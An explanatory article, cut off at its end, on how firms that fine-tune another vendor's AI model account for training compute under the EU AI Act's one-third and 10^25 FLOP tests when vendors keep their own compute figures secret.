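# Compute accounting in AI supply chains when vendors keep training compute confidential

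## Training compute, legal thresholds and the firms that build on other firms' models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and officials in the United States have used it to decide which models carry extra legal duties, mainly because a developer can work it out early and it roughly tracks what a model can do. Counting these operations is fairly easy when one company trains a model from start to finish, but harder when a second company trains the finished model further on its own data and puts the result on the market. Whether the second company takes on legal duties can then depend on how much compute it used relative to the first company, which often keeps its own figure secret.

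Amazon's Nova models are closed, meaning that customers can use them and train them further, but Amazon does not offer the model files for public download. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out the machines for the extra training. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, one type of job on the Nova Lite model takes seven servers for 16 hours. Each server has eight Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU). A firm that runs this job therefore knows that its own training takes 896 GPU-hours (7 × 16 × 8).

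A firm that modifies one of Amazon's models must compare its own training compute with a figure Amazon does not publish. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against model developers, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a firm normally becomes answerable for a modified model once its own training compute exceeds a third of the original's. When asked about Nova Premier, then its flagship model, Amazon answered, "We do not disclose compute values publicly", according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. The company also declined to give the amount of training data or the number of chips. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

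### Training in stages

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning follows, using a smaller set of selected material, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

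A vendor has normally done some of this training before another firm starts work on the model. The second firm's base model is the model it starts from, whether or not the vendor has already fine-tuned it. Base compute (B) is the number of operations the vendor used to train that model, and modification compute (F) is the number of operations the second firm adds.

Customers can now buy access to all of these stages. *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), an AWS service that opened in December 2025, lets a firm start from an early checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained Nova model, and mix its own data into the remaining training. AWS says Reddit uses the service for content moderation and Nimbus Therapeutics is building a drug-discovery assistant with it. The scoring programs for reinforcement learning can be elaborate, such as physics simulators.

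The exact value of B matters only if F can be large relative to B. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and the highest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are out of date for at least some firms. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own additional training at 85% of the total. On those figures, F was about three times B for Composer 2 and between five and six times B for Composer 2.5. The figures are Cursor's own, and it gave the first after users had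 found traces of Kimi in the product and pressed for an explanation, so it had a reason to stress its own contribution. Even so, they would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for F to be only a few per cent of B.

### Two ways to count

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Since training totals run to more than twenty digits, people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computing.

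One way to reach the total starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because running each token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens needs 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

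The other way starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. U is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method, or another, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

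With the second formula the firm tuning Nova Lite can turn its 896 GPU-hours into operations. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100; at 50% utilisation the job comes to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This is probably too high, since only two of the seven servers do the training of Nova Lite itself. Two more generate its attempts, and the other three run helper models that score or steady the process. (Which of those operations belong in the total depends on the counting rule.)

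Nova Lite's undisclosed training compute hardly matters for a job of this size. The job would exceed a third of that compute only if Nova Lite took less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and the Commission estimates that even a one-billion-parameter model typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. A firm that runs hundreds of such jobs, or joins in at the pre-training stage, can't rule out exceeding a third as easily.

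The firm also cannot apply either formula to the vendor's training compute without the vendor's inputs, and some developers now release fewer of these than before. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

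### Why legislators count compute

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, but they can't measure that directly. Heim and Koessler's argument for using training compute as a substitute begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models are more useful to someone who wants to misuse them, and people rely on them in more places, so their failures do more harm.

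Much of the case for compute thresholds, though, is practical. Developers plan large training runs in detail because the runs are expensive, so they can estimate compute before training begins, while there is still time to tighten security around the model. They can't test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released. Compute is also hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting compute while using the same methods will produce a weaker model. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without looking at the model's design or data. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, which keeps most small companies and university groups out of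 scope.

These advantages apply only to the party that did the training or to someone who can see its records. Nova's training compute, B, is "easily measurable" for Amazon, but a firm that fine-tunes Nova can't easily measure it or get it early. The argument for compute thresholds developed around companies that train their own models, and it doesn't really address firms that build on someone else's.

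Supporters of compute thresholds readily admit another weakness, which is that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. Compute is related to prediction error, error to ability, and ability to risk, but each link is loose. Some models trained with a great deal of compute are harmless, while some trained with less compute are harmful. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so any fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. The researcher Sara Hooker raised objections like these in 2024. Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism and conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, identifying models for closer examination but not determining what safeguards they need.

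The Commission also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach. It gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech but might take 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

Three training-compute thresholds come up often. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission will normally regard a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider (the party legally answerable for it on the EU market) must then have documentation and a copyright policy, among other things. Above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. In the United States, Executive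 Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government above 10^26 FLOP.

### Who holds which number

Four roles matter in the supply chain, though one company may fill several. The vendor trains and supplies the base model. A fine-tuning host provides the machines and software for further training. The downstream modifier decides on that training and supplies the data. An application firm builds a product around a model, modified or not, without training anything itself. Its F is zero, so it has nothing to calculate, but it may well want to know who is responsible for the model in its product.

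Legal writing often defines these categories differently. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, count as a downstream developer anyone who modifies another party's model "via fine-tuning, scaffolding, or other techniques". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps, for example. It can make a model considerably more capable without any training, so a test based on training compute will miss it. Their concern about downstream firms also applies to modifiers in the narrow sense. A vendor may train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a modifier can undo that training, sometimes by accident. They also point out that the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to spot or limit the risks it has added.

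Which firm knows which figure depends largely on how the modifier accesses the weights. When a customer tunes a model through a vendor's interface, it uploads data, the vendor runs the job on machines it controls, and the customer gets access to the tuned model but never holds its weights. The vendor has B and the chip records from which F can be calculated. The customer knows roughly how much data it sent but can't convert that into operations without the parameter count, so it may lack both figures. The customer may not even count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

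Tuning Nova on rented servers is an intermediate case. The customer can work out F from its server-hours, while Amazon, as both vendor and host, could know both F and B. It is less clear who controls the weights. AWS tells customers that every model they build remains theirs, but here AWS manages the storage that holds the saved checkpoints.

A modifier that downloads an open-weight model can train it on its own machines, in which case it can account for F on its own, or it can hire a host. AWS, for instance, tunes Alibaba's Qwen models for customers. AWS can then see the server-hours and Alibaba knows the base compute, but neither needs to tell the other.

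Having the files does reveal a model's size. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* on deeplearning.ai. That supplies P, or something close to it, for the first formula, but not D, because the weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on. For D, the modifier relies on whatever the vendor chooses to publish, and vendors that release weights have not reliably disclosed how they trained their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, on a scale of 0 to 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all assessed on models that anyone can download, averaged 30. Training compute was among the subjects that companies in general disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, another open-weight developer and one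 of the better scorers, had reported a training figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the previous year's index but gave none in 2025.

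## What counts as a model's training compute

Two companies could train identical models and publish very different figures for training compute, because training involves a lot of computing that doesn't directly update the finished model's weights. A developer may use a second model to generate training data or grade answers, and may train several versions that it later abandons. The European Commission sets out which of this computing counts in an annex to its guidelines. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

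### Two definitions

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, training compute means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a systemic-risk model, it means the cumulative compute used for training, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission also uses the cumulative count to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, so a developer near 10^25 FLOP has to keep both totals.

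The gap between them can be large. Suppose a vendor uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's weights and another 3.9 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The cumulative total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, so the model normally stays in the ordinary class and its training compute, B, is 6 × 10^24. If generating the data had taken 4.1 × 10^24 instead, the total would have been 1.01 × 10^25. The model would then be presumed to pose systemic risk, and B would jump to 1.01 × 10^25. The modifier's limit of one third of B would rise from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.4 × 10^24, even though the compute used to update the weights hadn't changed. A customer who doesn't know the model's class can't tell what the vendor's figure should include.

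The Commission defines training compute for models but not for modifications, so it is also slightly unclear which definition applies to the modifier's own compute, F. The natural reading is that both sides of the comparison use the same definition.

For the seven-server job on Amazon's Nova Lite, the choice changes F by a factor of up to 3.5. If all seven servers are equally busy, the two that update the weights perform about 4.6 × 10^20 of the job's 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The cumulative count also includes the servers that generate the model's attempts and, apparently, those that run the helper models, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train helper models but not the compute used to run them.

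Even the narrower definition is unclear about reinforcement learning. A developer calculates each update from the model's own attempts, so one could say that generating the attempts contributes directly to the update, but the Commission has not said in its guidelines how the definition treats such cases. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would count generating the attempts. It includes any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move only about 10^11, so a count of updates alone would miss more than 99% of the compute.

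### What goes into the cumulative count

Several items on the Commission's list concern models that help train other models. Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A reward model grades another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

| Computing | Counted? | The Commission's reason |
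|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | They update the weights directly |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to find the ones it kept |
| Training behind inherited or merged weights | Yes | No separate reason; it follows from the general rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
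| Training the parent model in distillation | No | The Commission gives none |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | No | The Commission gives none |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The Commission gives none |

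The treatment of synthetic data changed between the draft and the final text. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the draft put out for comment that April, allowed "reasonable estimates" with a documented method because a developer might be unable to calculate the compute used to generate data with somebody else's model. A firm that buys a finished dataset, for example, may not know how many examples were generated and rejected to produce it. The final annex has no such passage for synthetic data, only a general tolerance of 30% and a duty to document assumptions. It does say that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It also adds the exemption for public data, so, oddly, a developer can apparently remove the compute used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing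 the dataset.

Erben and colleagues had advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Anyone who has such data can store it and train other models on it, as with human-written text, and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. Erben and colleagues also didn't want to treat a company that makes data in-house differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted, and the Commission followed the Act.

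They give a reason for excluding the training of teachers and reward models, which the Commission does not. Nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of such a model's training ends up in the final model. Even where a developer can measure an improvement in ability, it can't convert that into a number of operations. So they would count the compute used to run a fixed teacher but not the compute used to train it.

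The exclusion leaves out compute that matters. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, the early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. OpenAI researchers also credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong reward model. A regulator looking at the cumulative count would see, at most, the compute used to run the teacher and reward models.

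### Inherited compute in a supply chain

When a firm trains a model from existing weights, the model's training compute includes the compute used to produce those weights. If only one vendor has trained the weights, the total is the vendor's training compute plus the firm's own. The total is harder to calculate when several vendors have trained them in turn.

A firm can merge two vendors' models using almost no compute, for instance by averaging the corresponding weights. If one model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other 5 × 10^24, the merged model has a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold even though the firm has trained nothing. The firm needs both vendors' figures to find this out.

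It may need more than that. If both vendors started from the same open-weight model, and that model accounts for 4 × 10^24 operations in each figure, then the merged model took only 7 × 10^24 operations in total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared ancestor once. The Commission doesn't address the point, though counting the same operations twice would make little sense. Erben and colleagues also think summing can exaggerate, since merging usually improves a model much less than the combined compute would suggest. When a developer assembles one large model from several trained ones, they would count only the largest component's compute. They concede that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but knew of no sign that developers were doing so.

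Successive modifiers raise a different problem. Suppose a vendor uses 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it to update weights, and two firms in turn each add 2 × 10^24. Each firm adds less than 2.2 × 10^24, a third of the vendor's compute, but the final model's cumulative total is 1.06 × 10^25. The second firm can calculate that total only if it has both the vendor's figure and the first firm's, and the first firm may never have had the vendor's figure to pass on. It's also unclear whether the "original model" the second firm should compare its own training with is the vendor's model or the first firm's modified version, which has 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP behind it. The Commission doesn't discuss such chains.

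B can also change while a modifier is working. The Commission treats everything a vendor does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model, including training after release, and expects the vendor to keep monitoring its compute. A vendor might release a model at 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and continue with reinforcement learning until it reaches 6 × 10^24. A modifier that adds 1.6 × 10^24 has used more than a third of the first figure but less than a third of the second. The sensible choice is the figure for the weights the modifier received, because they don't include the later training. But the Commission doesn't specify a date for the comparison, and a total the vendor announces at launch or a year later may not match the weights a particular customer received. If Amazon published a total for its finished Nova model, for example, that figure would overstate the compute inherited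 by Nova Forge customers who start from an early checkpoint.

Distillation from a secret model works out quite differently. Imagine a closed model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A firm that fine-tunes it with a further 3 × 10^24 ends up with a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25. A firm that spends the same 3 × 10^24 training a separate student on the closed model's outputs counts only that amount, plus the cost of producing the outputs. The vendor's training figure drops out. (It would presumably return if the student started from some of the teacher's weights, because the rule on inherited weights would then apply.)

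### A second hidden number

The student's developer still has to account for running the teacher, and for that it needs to know the teacher's size. The same is true of any firm that buys private training data through a vendor's interface and needs a cumulative total. Producing text skips the part of training that adjusts the weights, so only two of the usual six operations per parameter remain:

C ≈ 2 × P × D

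Here P includes only the parameters active for each token. The firm can roughly determine D, the number of tokens processed, from its bill, but vendors often keep P secret. Processing ten billion tokens takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP if the vendor's model has 100 billion active parameters, and 2 × 10^22 if it has a trillion.

Generating data can easily take more compute than training on it. A student with 32 billion active parameters, the same as Cursor's Composer 2.5, needs about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train once on ten billion tokens. That is roughly the compute the smaller teacher needs to generate those tokens, and about a tenth of what the larger one needs. Generation takes more compute than a single pass of training once the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. Discarded samples also count, so a firm that keeps one token in ten has to count ten times as much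 generation for the same amount of training.

However, the largest figure for ten billion tokens is only 0.2% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, well inside the 30% margin, so most firms could guess the teacher's size badly without changing the result. The uncertainty starts to matter at around a trillion tokens, which would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate with the smaller teacher and 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, with the larger. Some developers do rely heavily on generated data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, but it considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case. For a typical fine-tuning firm, not knowing the teacher's parameter count is a much smaller problem than not knowing B.

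### Narrower and wider counts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body that includes leading AI developers, recommends a narrower count than the Commission's. It leaves out discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also leaves out calculations that are repeated only to save memory, which the Commission excludes without explaining why. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, all the compute counts towards one model. A chatbot and a safety filter that merely work side by side still count as two models. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each six-month period, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little.

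The Forum's rules are simple enough for different companies to apply in the same way, but excluding discarded versions is hard to defend in some cases. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the best has benefited from the other nine, just as it benefits from generating 100 samples and keeping 10. The Commission counts the rejected samples for that reason. The Forum also has no rule for synthetic data, distillation or reward models, so a developer could follow its advice and still omit much of the compute that Epoch AI describes.

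Some researchers would instead count all the compute the developer uses, exempting only open resources that it can obtain freely, and would have the developer itemise its estimates. Developers would then gain less by moving work into an excluded category. For example, a company that trains its own teacher model in order to distil it would have to count the teacher's training compute. The exemption means developers don't have to reconstruct the history of every dataset they download, and itemising lets a regulator see which parts of the total are well measured and which are guesses.

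But the total compute a developer uses is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Taken literally, this count would include failed research, so a careless developer's model would appear more capable than an efficient developer's. The exemption also causes trouble in supply chains. If it covers weights, a firm that downloads a free model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 would report only the 2 × 10^24, although the resulting model reflects 1.1 × 10^25. Lawmakers might exempt inherited compute deliberately, but the count would then measure the firm's effort rather than the model's likely abilities. The exemption presumably wouldn't cover a closed base model, so a firm building on one would still need the vendor's figure.

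Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, are more concerned with developers who use existing models to stay under a threshold. For distillation and other kinds of reuse, they suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold. A student model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then count as 10^25. This would reduce distillation's advantage under the Commission's rules, but the evidence doesn't support a single multiplier. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched others with 60% less compute (a 2.5-fold saving), while another developer distilled a model with 50 times less.

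One proposal is to ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or in total, and count it after that. The aim is to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining under another name. The figure comes from a scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1% in that data, so the threshold is based on a 2% fall, which is enough to be confident that the model has improved. This requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. Because the rule adds up successive rounds of fine-tuning, it would also catch some chains of modifiers who each stay below the limit.

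The weakness of the 15% rule is that prediction error on general text is a poor measure of what a small amount of well-chosen training can do. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, is a stronger counterexample. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Epoch AI thinks the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so the 15% rule would have ignored it.

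The rule also makes the counted compute jump abruptly at 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it for the revoked American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have received another 14%, taking the true total to 1.026 × 10^26, and still have counted as below the threshold. A fine-tuning firm also can't tell whether it has reached 15% of the original compute unless it knows the original figure.

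## Which legal tests need the vendor's number

A legal test can use training compute in three ways, and a firm that fine-tunes another company's model needs the vendor's figure for two of them. B is again the compute the vendor used to train the base model, and F is the compute the firm adds.

| Kind of test | Condition | What the firm must know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | F is greater than a fraction of B | F and B | The EU's test for when a modifier becomes a provider |
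| Cumulative | B + F is greater than a fixed line | F and B | The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP |
| Own-compute | F is greater than a fixed line | F, and sometimes the class of the base model | The fine-tuning rule in California's vetoed SB 1047 |

A firm rarely needs to know the vendor's training compute, B, exactly. Under a relative test with a fraction of one third, it only has to know whether B is less than three times its own training compute, F. Under a cumulative test with a threshold of 10^25, it has to know whether B is more than 10^25 minus F. A large B takes the firm out of scope under the relative test, because the firm's own training is then small by comparison, but brings it into scope under the cumulative test, because the firm inherits more compute. The EU uses both tests, so a cautious firm would assume a low B for the relative test and a high B for the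 cumulative test.

A firm can usually apply an own-compute test from its own records. But some of these tests cover only firms that start from a model in a regulated class, such as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The firm then has to know whether B exceeds that threshold. The vendor can disclose this without disclosing B, but if it doesn't, the firm may be no better off than under the other kinds of test.

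### The EU's one-third test

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Its preamble says only that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". The European Commission filled this gap with an idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Such a change is hard for a firm to measure in advance, so the Commission uses compute as an indicator. The modifier normally becomes a provider if the compute used for the modification (F) is greater than one third of the compute used to train the original model (B).

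The Commission's draft of April 2025 proposed a fixed line that would not have required B. A modifier would have become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the compute threshold for general-purpose models (then 10^22 FLOP). That is only about twice the estimate for the seven-server job on Amazon's Nova Lite. The final test is far more lenient towards ordinary fine-tuning, but it makes the modifier's status depend on B, which the vendor may keep secret.

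The Commission's argument for a relative threshold is about treating small and large models equally. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed line would catch a modest change to a large model and miss a drastic change to a small one. The formula for dense models shows how the ratio avoids this. If D_F is the number of tokens the modifier trains on and D_B the number the vendor trained on, then:

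F / B = (6 × P × D_F) / (6 × P × D_B) = D_F / D_B

The parameter count, P, cancels out, so the one-third test depends only on the number of training tokens. If the vendor trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier reaches the limit at 5 trillion. Training on those 5 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for one with 400 billion.

This is a good reason for the threshold to rise with the number of parameters, but a weaker reason for it to rise with the amount of data the vendor used. If one model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and another of the same size on 30 trillion, a firm that trains each on another 2 trillion becomes the provider of the first modified model but not of the second. One could defend this by saying that a model already trained on more data changes less when it sees a little extra, but the Commission doesn't make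 that argument. A threshold that rose only with the parameter count would also have been easier to apply to open-weight models, because a modifier can read the count from the files.

In reinforcement learning, using a lot of compute does not imply using a lot of new data. A firm may use most of its compute to generate the model's attempts at problems, and it can reuse the same problems many times, so it could pass one third of B with a small dataset. This weakens one of the Commission's reasons for the test, namely that a modification of this size will probably have involved a lot of new data, so it makes sense for the modifier to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

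The Commission gives two other reasons. Authorities and companies that build on the modified model may need to know how its properties have changed, which justifies documentation duties. And if the base model already posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks its vendor can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk, so the modifier should assess it.

These reasons support having a threshold, but they don't show why it should be a third. The Commission says it expects significant changes at that level, but cites no experiments or calculation. A third may be too high for reasoning training, since Epoch AI estimates that the large improvement in OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% extra compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion for now. It calls the test primarily forward-looking, expects more modifiers to become providers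 as they use more compute, and says it may change its approach.

Cursor's figures put at least one company well past the limit, since F for Composer 2 was about nine times a third of B. Cursor's statement settles the comparison without giving B itself, since a relative test depends only on the ratio. (Whether Cursor actually has a provider's duties also depends on other matters, such as whether it has placed the model on the EU market.)

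### How firm the limit is

The one-third test is an "indicative criterion" in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but in practice the Commission's reading will matter a great deal until a court rejects it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test a little differently from its guidelines. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, a firm below that limit could still become a provider, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and compute is only an indicator of that. For example, a firm might use very little compute to remove a model's refusals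 to help with weapons. The Commission could conceivably regard this as a significant change in systemic risk, though its statements so far suggest that it doesn't intend to pursue small modifications.

A contract can reduce some of the uncertainty. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, suggests that vendors consider stating in their licences that a customer who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Both companies would then know what they had agreed without calculating F or B. Such a clause presumably wouldn't bind the Commission, which could still find the modification too small to make the customer a provider. Orrick also warns that additional terms could be risky for open-source vendors, who are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties only if their licence lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

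### What a firm owes once it crosses

The consequences of crossing the limit depend on the base model's class. If the base model is an ordinary general-purpose model and the modified one stays in that class, the new provider's duties are fairly light. According to the Commission, it has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it used. A new provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The new provider can add its documentation to the vendor's, so it doesn't have to reconstruct how the vendor trained the model.

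If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider then has all the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification, although they do limit documentation duties that way. Such a limit would be hard to apply because a firm can't sensibly test only the behaviour that its own training produced.

The firm must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The notification should give the compute figure that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explain how the firm estimated it, including any approximations it made because precise information wasn't available. A firm without the vendor's records could presumably rely on this allowance for approximations. For a firm that modifies a systemic-risk model, though, it isn't obvious whether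 the figure that triggered the duty is F, which exceeded the limit, or F together with B, which set the limit.

### The 10^25 presumption

The second EU test is in the AI Act itself. A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them when its cumulative compute, including any inherited from a vendor, is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

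A recent revision of the AI Act left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and made many smaller changes, but in the chapter on general-purpose models it altered only a provision on codes of practice. The consolidated text of *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk still has the same figure.

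The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it had not committed to a change. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to the same report. Until the Commission changes the threshold, more vendors will enter the systemic-risk class, and more modifiers will start from models in that class.

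A firm that modifies a model below the 10^25 line has to apply both EU tests in turn. The one-third test indicates whether the firm is a provider. If it is, the cumulative test shows whether its model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Together the tests imply, though the Commission doesn't mention it, that the total, B + F, can exceed 10^25 only if F is greater than 2.5 × 10^24. This is because a firm that crosses the one-third limit has a B of less than three times F, so the total is less than four times F.

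On these figures, a firm that adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP or less therefore can't become the provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever the vendor's number is. That much compute costs a little under $2 million at Heim and Koessler's rental prices. Most fine-tuning firms spend far less, and for them B matters only to the lighter set of duties. This result assumes that both tests use the same count of compute, which they don't always do. It also doesn't cover models that the Commission individually classifies as systemic-risk for reasons other than compute.

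The two tests can also leave nobody responsible for a model's systemic risk. Suppose B is 9.5 × 10^24 and F is 3 × 10^24. The modified model's compute totals 1.25 × 10^25, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But F is less than a third of B, so the modifier normally isn't a provider. The vendor's own model is below the 10^25 threshold, and another company's independent modification doesn't count as part of it. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, on the grounds that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but its guidelines don't specify whether it would.

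A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission says that this standard will rise as models improve, and that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A modifier whose model is only slightly above 10^25 may therefore have a reasonable case, but it would have to make that case largely without the vendor's help. The Commission strongly advises providers to submit other relevant information, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and how the developer selected its data. For a closed base model, much of this is as secret as B. The modifier can offer benchmark results instead, but it has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

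### California's two readings

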